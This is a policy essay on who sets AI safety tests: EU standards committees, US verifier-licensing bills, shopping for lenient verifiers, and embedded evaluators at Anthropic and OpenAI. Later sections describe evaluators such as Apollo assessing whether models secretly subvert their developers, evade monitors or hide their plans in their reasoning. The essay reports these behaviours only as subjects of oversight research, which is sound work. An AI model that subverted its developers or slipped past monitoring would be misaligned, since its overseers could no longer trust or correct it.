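Public comment lets people who couldn't attend the meetings contribute. In Europe, the formal enquiry comes once the draft is complete, when changing its basic approach would mean redoing months of work. A commenter might persuade JTC 21 to fix an ambiguous definition, but would have a harder time persuading it to change what the standard measures.

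Requiring a committee to explain why it rejected a comment is useful because others can then question the reason. ANSI requires standards developers to tell objectors in writing what they did about each objection and why. If Halden's committee replied that ten attempts would cost too much, the answer wouldn't change the test, but a regulator could ask for the cost figures. This helps much less if outsiders can't see the exchange, and CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the participating organisations.

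An appeal under ANSI's system can overturn a standard if the committee broke its procedures. ANSI doesn't judge the committee's technical choices, so a weak test would stand if everyone had followed the rules. The EU's formal objection is stronger because it can be based on a standard's failure to satisfy the law, but only Parliament and the member states can bring one. Under Circular A-119, US agencies can similarly decline to use a standard that doesn't suit their legal purpose.

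### Openness about interests

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, require consultants to disclose their clients, and make minutes and working documents public, much as the Commission's own expert groups must do.

The Commission objected that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers and their expertise. This is a good argument against copying the whole rule, but not against disclosure, since a Microsoft engineer could disclose her employer and keep her seat. The Commission also argued that publishing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, because they sell standards. That might justify withholding a draft, but it is a poor reason to withhold a list of members' employers.

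European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho acknowledged the efforts to make the process inclusive but considered public access to agendas, minutes and the committee's composition unresolved (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). On 27 November, she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Making the members' employers public would at least allow the dispute over the 55% figure to be settled.

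### Independent chairs and the Code of Practice

The EU tried a different way of writing rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The AI Act called for a Code of Practice that providers could use to show compliance until harmonised standards existed. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. These chairs wrote the text, so no developer's employee was its editor.

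The Commission received 430 submissions before drafting began, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and released the final Code in July 2025.

Model providers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants couldn't attend. Corporate Europe Observatory complained in January 2025 that providers would do most of the work. The group probably underestimated the chairs, but its complaint about access was fair. The chairs had good reasons to ask developers privately about security and unreleased models, but less reason to discuss privately how strict the rules should be. Publishing a summary of each company's requests would have let others respond to them.

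The provision for outside evaluation of the most powerful models narrowed between drafts. Under the March draft, signatories were to obtain independent assessments of "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm, before release, and testing the model was one part of the assessment. Under the final Code, independent evaluators are to test the model, which gives them less opportunity to question the developer's overall case for safety. A signatory can also go without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searches for qualified ones and finds none. The timing doesn't show whether providers asked for the change or the chairs doubted that enough qualified assessors existed.

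Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard, because following it doesn't create a presumption of compliance. But as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models, so the Code remains the main detailed guide to their developers' obligations.

The chairs' independence protected the drafting, but the chairs don't run the Code now. The AI Office interprets it when supervising providers and is responsible for encouraging reviews and updates. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories, where they discuss how to apply the Code and comment on guidance. Signatories can't amend the text, but they can influence what it means in practice, since the meaning of a phrase like "similarly safe" will depend heavily on the first few cases the AI Office accepts.

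Others have fewer regular opportunities to argue about such cases. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reported in May 2026 that the Ombudsman was examining possible gaps between the AI Act and a related code of practice. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) records that in October she closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy use and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data. An ombudsman can investigate and recommend, but can't rewrite the code.

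The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, could provide a more regular check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum's members elected two co-chairs in November, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views. The AI Office could publish the interpretations that signatories propose and give the Forum a few weeks to respond before accepting them. The non-commercial members would need paid technical staff to make much use of that time.

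## If the state licenses private verifiers, who decides what they check?

The European Union relies on committees to turn its legal requirements for AI into technical rules. Some American lawmakers would rather have the government license private firms to assess AI developers and let those firms compete for customers. Most of their bills call these firms independent verification organisations (IVOs).

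### From an outcome to a test

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a version of this idea in 2023, which Hadfield calls "regulatory markets". According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators, which governments would license and hold accountable for safety. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, adds that Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator penalise its own customers.

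The non-profit Fathom promotes a milder version, based on a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would get some protection from lawsuits.

In both versions, the government chooses an outcome and a private firm works out how to test for it. Suppose a state decides that AI models must not make attacks on company networks significantly more common. A licensed verifier might test a model by having it try to break into 40 simulated networks, ten times each. If attackers found a new method next month, the verifier could add it to the test without waiting for the legislature. For this reason, King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the main federal bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. Supporters also expect verifiers to understand AI better than an agency would, and to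 improve their methods to beat their competitors.

But the outcome leaves most of the test unspecified, and the developer usually chooses the verifier. Suppose three licensed verifiers all use Halden's 40 networks and a pass mark of 50%, but each allows a different number of attempts at each network. Halden's model should score about 89% with ten attempts, 59% with four and 20% with one. All three verifiers are honest, and each could defend its method to the state. If Halden hires the one that allows a single attempt, it decides the number of attempts as effectively as if it had written the test.

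Developers can also influence the criteria after they hire a verifier. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence says that "a hundred percent of the time" she works with the client to define what "good" means. One client worried that an AI system in its cars would distract drivers, and her team had to design a test because no standard one existed. The client probably knew more than anyone about how drivers would use the system, and excluding the client would have made the test worse, but the client also had a product to sell. Where the state has set only a broad outcome, an IVO will often need to work out what "good" means with the developer it is assessing.

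### Five laws and bills

California's legislature repeatedly changed who would write the criteria as it considered SB 813. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies for three years at a time. Each body would have set its own requirements and certified the models that met them. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, though the injured person could have tried to prove otherwise. Only this liability shield failed, although LawAI describes SB 813 itself as having failed.

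By June 2026 the bill had the state decide what verifiers would check. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a version in which a seven-member commission would write a minimum standard and a more demanding one. Businesses that develop or use AI would have had two of the seven seats. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could understand fields as different as healthcare and transport, and pointed to the thousands of experts in established standards organisations. The worry was reasonable, but the committee suggested a simple answer: working groups could draft standards for the commission to adopt. The Chamber had also signed a letter opposing another bill, partly because AI auditors lacked clear standards.

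The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September does not create a commission. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how firms can qualify as IVOs. Applicants must submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. The agency could presumably reject an applicant with weak methods, and it can identify existing standards for IVOs to follow, but the law doesn't require the state to write a test or set a pass mark.

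The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors". Competitors may expose one another's self-serving suggestions, but they have less reason to object to a lenient method that would help them all.

SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. A developer that hires one may pay market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Halden therefore couldn't offer a bonus for a pass, but it could hire a different IVO after a fail. In a lawsuit, an audit would be relevant evidence but wouldn't decide the case.

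AB 1405, the companion law to SB 813, regulates auditors but not the criteria they use. From 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must join a public register to sell certain AI audits in California, and the state can remove those who break the rules. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The digest of the final law mentions a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, and a general ban on relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. An auditor who hopes to work for Halden may now have to wait only until the audit ends.

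Connecticut seems to leave more of the job to the state. Its pilot, enacted in May 2026, lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state will set the risk standards and that companies can use a successful verification to support their case in court. The IVOs will still have to turn those standards into tests.

Ohio's HB 628, a bill introduced in December 2025, would give verifiers much more freedom. The state attorney general would license IVOs that were independent of the AI industry and had rigorous methods, and could withdraw a licence if the methods became obsolete. But each IVO would choose which risks to assess, so one with excellent, up-to-date tests for biased hiring might never have to test for cyberattacks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers, not IVOs, should decide which risks justify regulation.

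The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, large developers would need annual audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, much as Illinois's SB 315 requires. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, governance and precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

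This is a better question than whether a developer kept its promises, because an IVO could fail Halden for allowing only one attempt at each network, even if Halden's framework promised no more. But "acceptable" doesn't set a clear pass mark, here or in the EU's AI Act, and a firm that Halden pays would be the first to interpret it. The Commerce Department could narrow the interpretation, because it would license the IVOs, and its testing centre, CAISI, would develop evaluation standards.

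| Law or bill | Status | Who sets the goal | Who writes the tests | Must developers use a verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted; agency criteria due by January 2028 | State agency may identify standards | Each IVO proposes its own | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; register due by January 2029 | Not addressed | Not addressed | No |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted May 2026 | State | Approved IVOs, under state standards | No |
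| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Each IVO chooses its risks | Each IVO | No |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee, September 2026 | Congress, with an "acceptable" level of risk | Developer writes the framework and an IVO judges it; CAISI develops standards | Yes, if very large |

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* in September that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act. According to Trahan's office, the federal government would take over the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois if the act passes.

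### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Developers can also propose criteria directly to legislators. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic reportedly took to Congress. Under that draft, the government would act only if an evaluation found that "imminent catastrophic risk is posed" by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. The potential harm would have to be at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

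These figures have a precedent in California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way. In June, Anthropic recommended that federal law follow that definition. But SB 53 uses it to decide which dangers developers must plan for and report, while the draft would use it to decide when the government may step in. A threshold that is sensible for planning and reporting may be much too high for intervention, because a government that waits until a catastrophe is imminent has little time to prevent it.

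The FRONTIER Act raises a similar concern. The bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending" one, which leaves room for officials to disagree about how soon a risk must be to count as "impending." Fathom (2026) supports the act but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses earlier.

The figures are less precise than they look, because someone has to translate a test result into deaths or dollars. Halden's model breaks into 20% of the simulated networks on a single attempt. Suppose each real break-in would cost $5 million. An evaluator who expects criminals to attack 500 companies would predict 100 break-ins and $500 million of damage, which is below the threshold. One who expects 2,000 attacks would predict $2 billion. Neither number of attacks comes from the test, and Halden would have good reason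 to prefer the first evaluator.

Kalkar and colleagues object that criteria like these put a developer's view of AI risk ahead of harms that are already common, such as those from AI systems that screen job applicants. This objection is strong if the threshold determines what evaluators study, but weaker if the threshold only triggers emergency powers, because other laws can deal with biased hiring. Legislators would have to make sure that those laws exist and that someone has money to test compliance.

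Anthropic isn't the only company involved in drafting. Amuse on X, citing the Washington Examiner, writes that OpenAI's lobbyists support regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act. Semafor reported that AI labs and advocacy groups were commenting on a separate Senate safety bill before the public could read it. Lobbying is a normal part of lawmaking, and the labs may have useful corrections, but outsiders can't point out a lenient definition in a bill they haven't seen.

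### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Halden could benefit from a choice of verifiers even if it knew nothing about their methods. Suppose its model is unsafe, and each of five verifiers independently has a 30% chance of wrongly passing it. Halden could hire them one at a time until one passes the model, then publish only that report. Its chance of getting a pass would rise from 30% with one verifier to 51% with two and 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) with all five.

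This calculation assumes that the verifiers make independent mistakes. If they all used the same flawed test, they would all give the same answer, and Halden would gain nothing by trying more of them. Supporters of regulatory markets want verifiers to develop different methods, which should help the field learn what works, but different methods also give developers more to gain from shopping around for a lenient verifier.

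A rule that developers must disclose every verifier they hire, including those they drop, would let readers see the four failures that came before a pass. But it wouldn't reveal an informal conversation in which a verifier described its methods and Halden decided not to hire it.

Critics often compare this problem with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. According to Scholl, if an employee of one agency thought a bundle didn't deserve the top AAA rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, just as it would license IVOs.

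In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), the finance researchers John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, bundles of debt that banks cut into slices and sold. They found that a leading credit rating agency often gave its AAA rating to a larger share of a bundle than its own main model supported. Bundles with larger upward adjustments to the model's figure later suffered worse downgrades. Before April 2007, more than 90% of the AAA-rated bundles met only the default standard the agency had set for AA, the next grade down.

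Banks may not have needed to shop around much. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Tang found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than slices rated by only one of them. If the banks had just been picking the more generous agency, the slices rated by both should have defaulted less often. The researchers concluded that the agencies had relaxed their judgements when a competitor was more lenient.

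If AI verifiers behaved in the same way, the 30% in Halden's case would rise. Suppose the five verifiers, worried about losing customers, each began passing the unsafe model half the time. Halden's chance of finding a pass would rise to 97%, and even a developer that hired the first verifier it met would have a 50% chance. Some evaluators already feel this pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in".

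In one respect, the incentives could be worse for AI than they were for credit ratings. Investors who bought bad AAA debt lost their own money, so many of them had a reason to want honest ratings. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer, and Scholl suspects that some customers would prefer a verifier that asks for very little. But legislators know what happened to the rating agencies and can design the market differently.

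### Can the government discipline the market?

Fathom's main answer is that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work "does not hold up in the field". This should work fairly well for frequent harms. If a verifier passes a hiring tool that rejects qualified disabled applicants, complaints may arrive within months, and the state can compare the verifier's record with its competitors'.

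The threat is much weaker for rare catastrophes. If an IVO's leniency creates a 1% chance of a disaster each year, the chance of no disaster in ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the IVO would collect fees the whole time. Governments may also hesitate to close a verifier if there are only a few. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too little competition, and that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000.

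SB 813 doesn't clearly tie an IVO's designation to what happens after it passes a system. The agency's procedures for suspending IVOs must take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, incompetence and failures to follow appropriate standards, among other things. The list doesn't include passing a system that later causes harm. The agency might treat a serious mistake as a sign of incompetence, but it would be better if the procedures said so.

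An outcome audit could catch a lenient verifier before an accident. The government would retest some of the systems that IVOs had passed, using tasks that neither the IVOs nor the developers had seen. Suppose it retests one system in ten and detects 80% of the unsafe ones among them. If an IVO has wrongly passed 20 systems, there is an 81% chance of catching at least one, but the chance falls to 22% if it has wrongly passed only three. Since there are few frontier models, the government would probably have to retest all of them. It would also need staff who can write good tests, although the market was supposed to reduce the need for them. The FRONTIER Act instead provides for an annual review of the verifier market by the Government Accountability Office. According to Amuse on X, this would cover capacity, barriers to entry and independence. That is useful, but it wouldn't show whether an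 IVO's tests were any good.

Assigning verifiers to developers would stop shopping more directly. With one randomly assigned verifier, Halden's chance of a wrongful pass would go back to 30%. If it needed passes from two, the chance would fall to 9%. Requiring two passes would also reject more safe models. If each verifier had a 10% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, 19% of safe models would fail at least one assessment. An appeal to a third verifier could reduce that number, as long as the developer didn't choose that verifier.

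Competition for developers' business mainly rewards what developers want, which Scholl expects to be speed and low cost. He nevertheless objects that random assignment removes the competition that was supposed to improve verifiers' methods. The state could instead make verifiers compete on accuracy by giving more assignments to those that did well in outcome audits. Assignment works even better if the developer doesn't control the fee, which is the purpose of pooled funding.

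This still leaves open how much an assigned verifier should let the developer shape the test. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an IVO record its question, methods and evidence requirements before testing begins, and justify any later change. Halden could still argue that one attempt is enough, but an overseer could see when the IVO accepted that argument and whether it had already seen the score.

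### Insurers and government testers

LawAI would require developers to buy liability insurance in place of verification. An insurer that underestimated the danger of Halden's model would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a reason to insist on ten attempts instead of one. It could charge a higher premium for a risky model or refuse to cover it. The developer could still shop around for cheap cover, but the insurer that offered it would risk its own money.

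The incentive weakens as the possible harm grows. If Halden's policy pays at most $1 billion and an attack causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 2% of the loss. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and one widely used model could cause losses for many customers at once. They might respond by charging very high premiums or excluding the worst risks. An insurer also has reason to prevent harms only to the extent that a court would make its customer pay for them. Insurance therefore looks more promising for common, measurable harms than for the disasters that most of the verification bills address.

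The government could instead test AI models itself. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has argued that outside audits alone aren't enough. A public agency wouldn't need developers' business, and developers couldn't replace it with a more lenient competitor. The agency could also use classified information about real attackers when deciding how many attempts to allow. But it would have to compete with AI companies for staff and computing power, and a shortage of either could delay the release of safe models or lead to superficial tests.

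Public testers also face political pressure. An administration could ask for a lower pass mark to speed up AI development, or for a tougher test of models from a company it disliked. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, has argued that IVOs could protect technical findings from politics. Scholl calls this fanciful, pointing out that the facts about vaccine safety haven't kept vaccines out of politics.

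Freedman is probably right that several private firms are harder to pressure than one agency, but the advantage shrinks if all the firms need a licence from the same official. Under the FRONTIER Act that official would be an under secretary of commerce, a political appointee who could threaten to revoke a strict IVO's licence or keep renewing the licence of a lenient one. Congress could make either kind of pressure easier to detect by requiring officials to publish the test criteria before the results are known, and to give written reasons for changing a pass mark or revoking a licence.

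## Can an evaluator chosen by the developer decide what to test and publish?

No American verification law yet requires any frontier developer to give outside evaluators access, and Illinois's annual audits don't start until 2028. Until then, anyone who wants to study an unreleased model needs its developer's permission, and the terms of that permission can affect the result as much as the pass mark does.

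In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began agreeing terms with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal models, records and staff. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who tests, who pays, what the public sees and how results are interpreted. Some of the new agreements reduce that control.

### How a contract can shape a test

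Suppose Halden hires an outside firm to test its model for cyberattacks and lets the firm choose the method. Each attempt to break into a simulated network takes three hours, and Halden supplies equipment for one attempt at a time. The contract allows five days, so even testing day and night, the firm can make only 40 attempts, one at each of the 40 networks. Making ten attempts at each would take 50 days. The limits on time and equipment therefore leave the firm with the more lenient method, without Halden having to ask for it.

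Some evaluators get more than 20 working days before a release, while others get less than a week or no access. METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, ran short of time when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to work from incomplete records. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. The researchers praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

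Access also limits which questions an evaluator can answer. OpenAI has described its outside testing as open-ended work in which teams "apply their own methods", but a team that sees only the finished model can't use methods that require training records. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in September that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outsiders to examine training runs, including intermediate versions of a model and the reward signals that shaped its behaviour.

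A contract may also let the developer approve the evaluator's staff and choose which of its own employees they can interview. Employees know which records exist, and an evaluator can't request a log it doesn't know about.

The developer's last chance to influence an evaluation comes before publication. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Lawyers have reason to check for trade secrets, but communications staff are usually responsible for a company's image, so their role makes it harder for readers to be confident that OpenAI was checking only for secrets.

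A pilot that METR and Redwood ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August had tighter publication terms. CNA reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They couldn't independently disclose the redactions. That last term is the worst for readers, because they can't tell whether OpenAI removed something or the researchers had nothing to say.

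### The September pledges and the October negotiations

In his 12 September essay, Amodei called for companies to coordinate on testing and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match him and spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

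Evaluators soon published their own minimum conditions in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed. They ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they also argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

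Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, despite their pledges, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this description wasn't accurate for all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

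These replies don't fully contradict the anonymous sources, who may have wanted to strengthen the evaluators' position in the talks. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's answer depends on what it counts as confidential. A company that defines the term broadly enough can remove almost anything, even without approving the full text.

The companies' main worry was that embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, because an evaluator who has seen how Anthropic trains its models could reveal confidential information at OpenAI just by asking a well-informed question.

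Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. At the strictest of the six levels in METR's confidentiality policy, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they discuss the work under a codename.

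Even with good security, some redaction of an evaluator's published findings is hard to avoid, because facts that matter for safety can also be commercially valuable. Apollo wants to study reward signals to find out whether training encouraged deception, and a competitor might want the same signals to copy the model's abilities. The other measures also have drawbacks. Employees may be less candid in front of a colleague, and an evaluator that can work for only one developer at a time loses the chance to compare companies and becomes more dependent on that developer.

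### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

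METR is the only evaluator in the third and highest tier of a system that Anthropic is developing. Second-tier evaluators see less than METR but can also publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. First-tier evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and better publication rights afterwards. This seems a sensible way to build trust, but it gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic while reviewing its work. SecureBio would have less reason to soften its criticism if promotion depended on competence and security, under rules Anthropic published beforehand.

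Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is harder to call independent. In September Anthropic named it its first embedded evaluator, to work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The evaluators opposed this kind of tie in their open letter. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the company and receiving no funding from it. Faculty would fail the funding condition if Anthropic applied it to every tier.

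Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that banks get teams of rotating examiners, and that six people can't audit a frontier developer (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell's firm sells security services, but the small size of the team supports his objection. Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

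### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

| Developer and evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No approval needed; METR can dispute redactions |
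| Anthropic and SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Evaluations, adversarial testing and model behaviour | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four claims about subversion | Agreed models, periods, records and staff | Two reports; Apollo can explain the effect of redactions |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run; another test of monitoring planned | Samples of model versions and training, test and monitoring records | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
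| OpenAI and Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access", not defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

METR appears on both lists, but on different terms. At Anthropic it can look at risks and practices across the company. At OpenAI it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Since both agreements are with the same evaluator, its abilities can't explain the difference. The work at OpenAI might still be very valuable, because the largest run is an obvious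 place to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting. Goodfire studies how models work internally, and its assessments will mainly be read by OpenAI researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares the arrangement to contract work, though he welcomes the help. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but the possibility of another offer gives Goodfire a secondary interest that readers should know about.

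Critics mostly complained that OpenAI had promised more in September. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody forced it to, and should say clearly that OpenAI hasn't given those partners employee-level access.

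The announcement came soon after OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account, and outsiders don't have the evidence to settle the dispute. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators will learn less from being allowed to interview them.

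### Apollo's pilot

Apollo published unusually detailed terms. Six of its researchers will work within OpenAI for four months and assess whether models could secretly work against their developer. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, they will examine four claims:

1. Training gave models no reason to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Models don't attempt subversion even when demanding tests and red teaming try to provoke it.
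3. No model has tried it while in use inside OpenAI.
4. If a model did plan subversion, its reasoning would give it away.

The claims seem to have come from Apollo. On 1 October, more than six weeks before the announcement, Apollo published a post about four claims that developers must support in any argument that a model is safe from this kind of deception. If the claims did come from Apollo, it had considerable influence over what to measure. OpenAI's influence is mainly over the evidence.

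UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses the list of employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest additions. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

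These limits matter most for the third claim, because a single counterexample would refute it. Suppose a model attempts subversion in one of every 100,000 work sessions. If Apollo checks 50,000 sessions perfectly, it has about a 61% chance of finding nothing. With 300,000 sessions, the chance falls to 5%, so finding no attempts would be much stronger evidence. In either case, the evidence would be weaker if Apollo could read only the sessions that OpenAI's monitors had flagged, because it would miss whatever the monitors missed.

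Kalkar and colleagues usefully propose applying a finding only within a defined boundary and requiring the evaluator to list what it excluded and explain how the exclusions limit its conclusion. Apollo plans to do something similar in two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will describe the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms are much better than the July pilot's. Still, Apollo might conclude that training had encouraged subversion and be unable to publish the evidence. If OpenAI disputed the conclusion, readers would have to decide which of them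 to trust.

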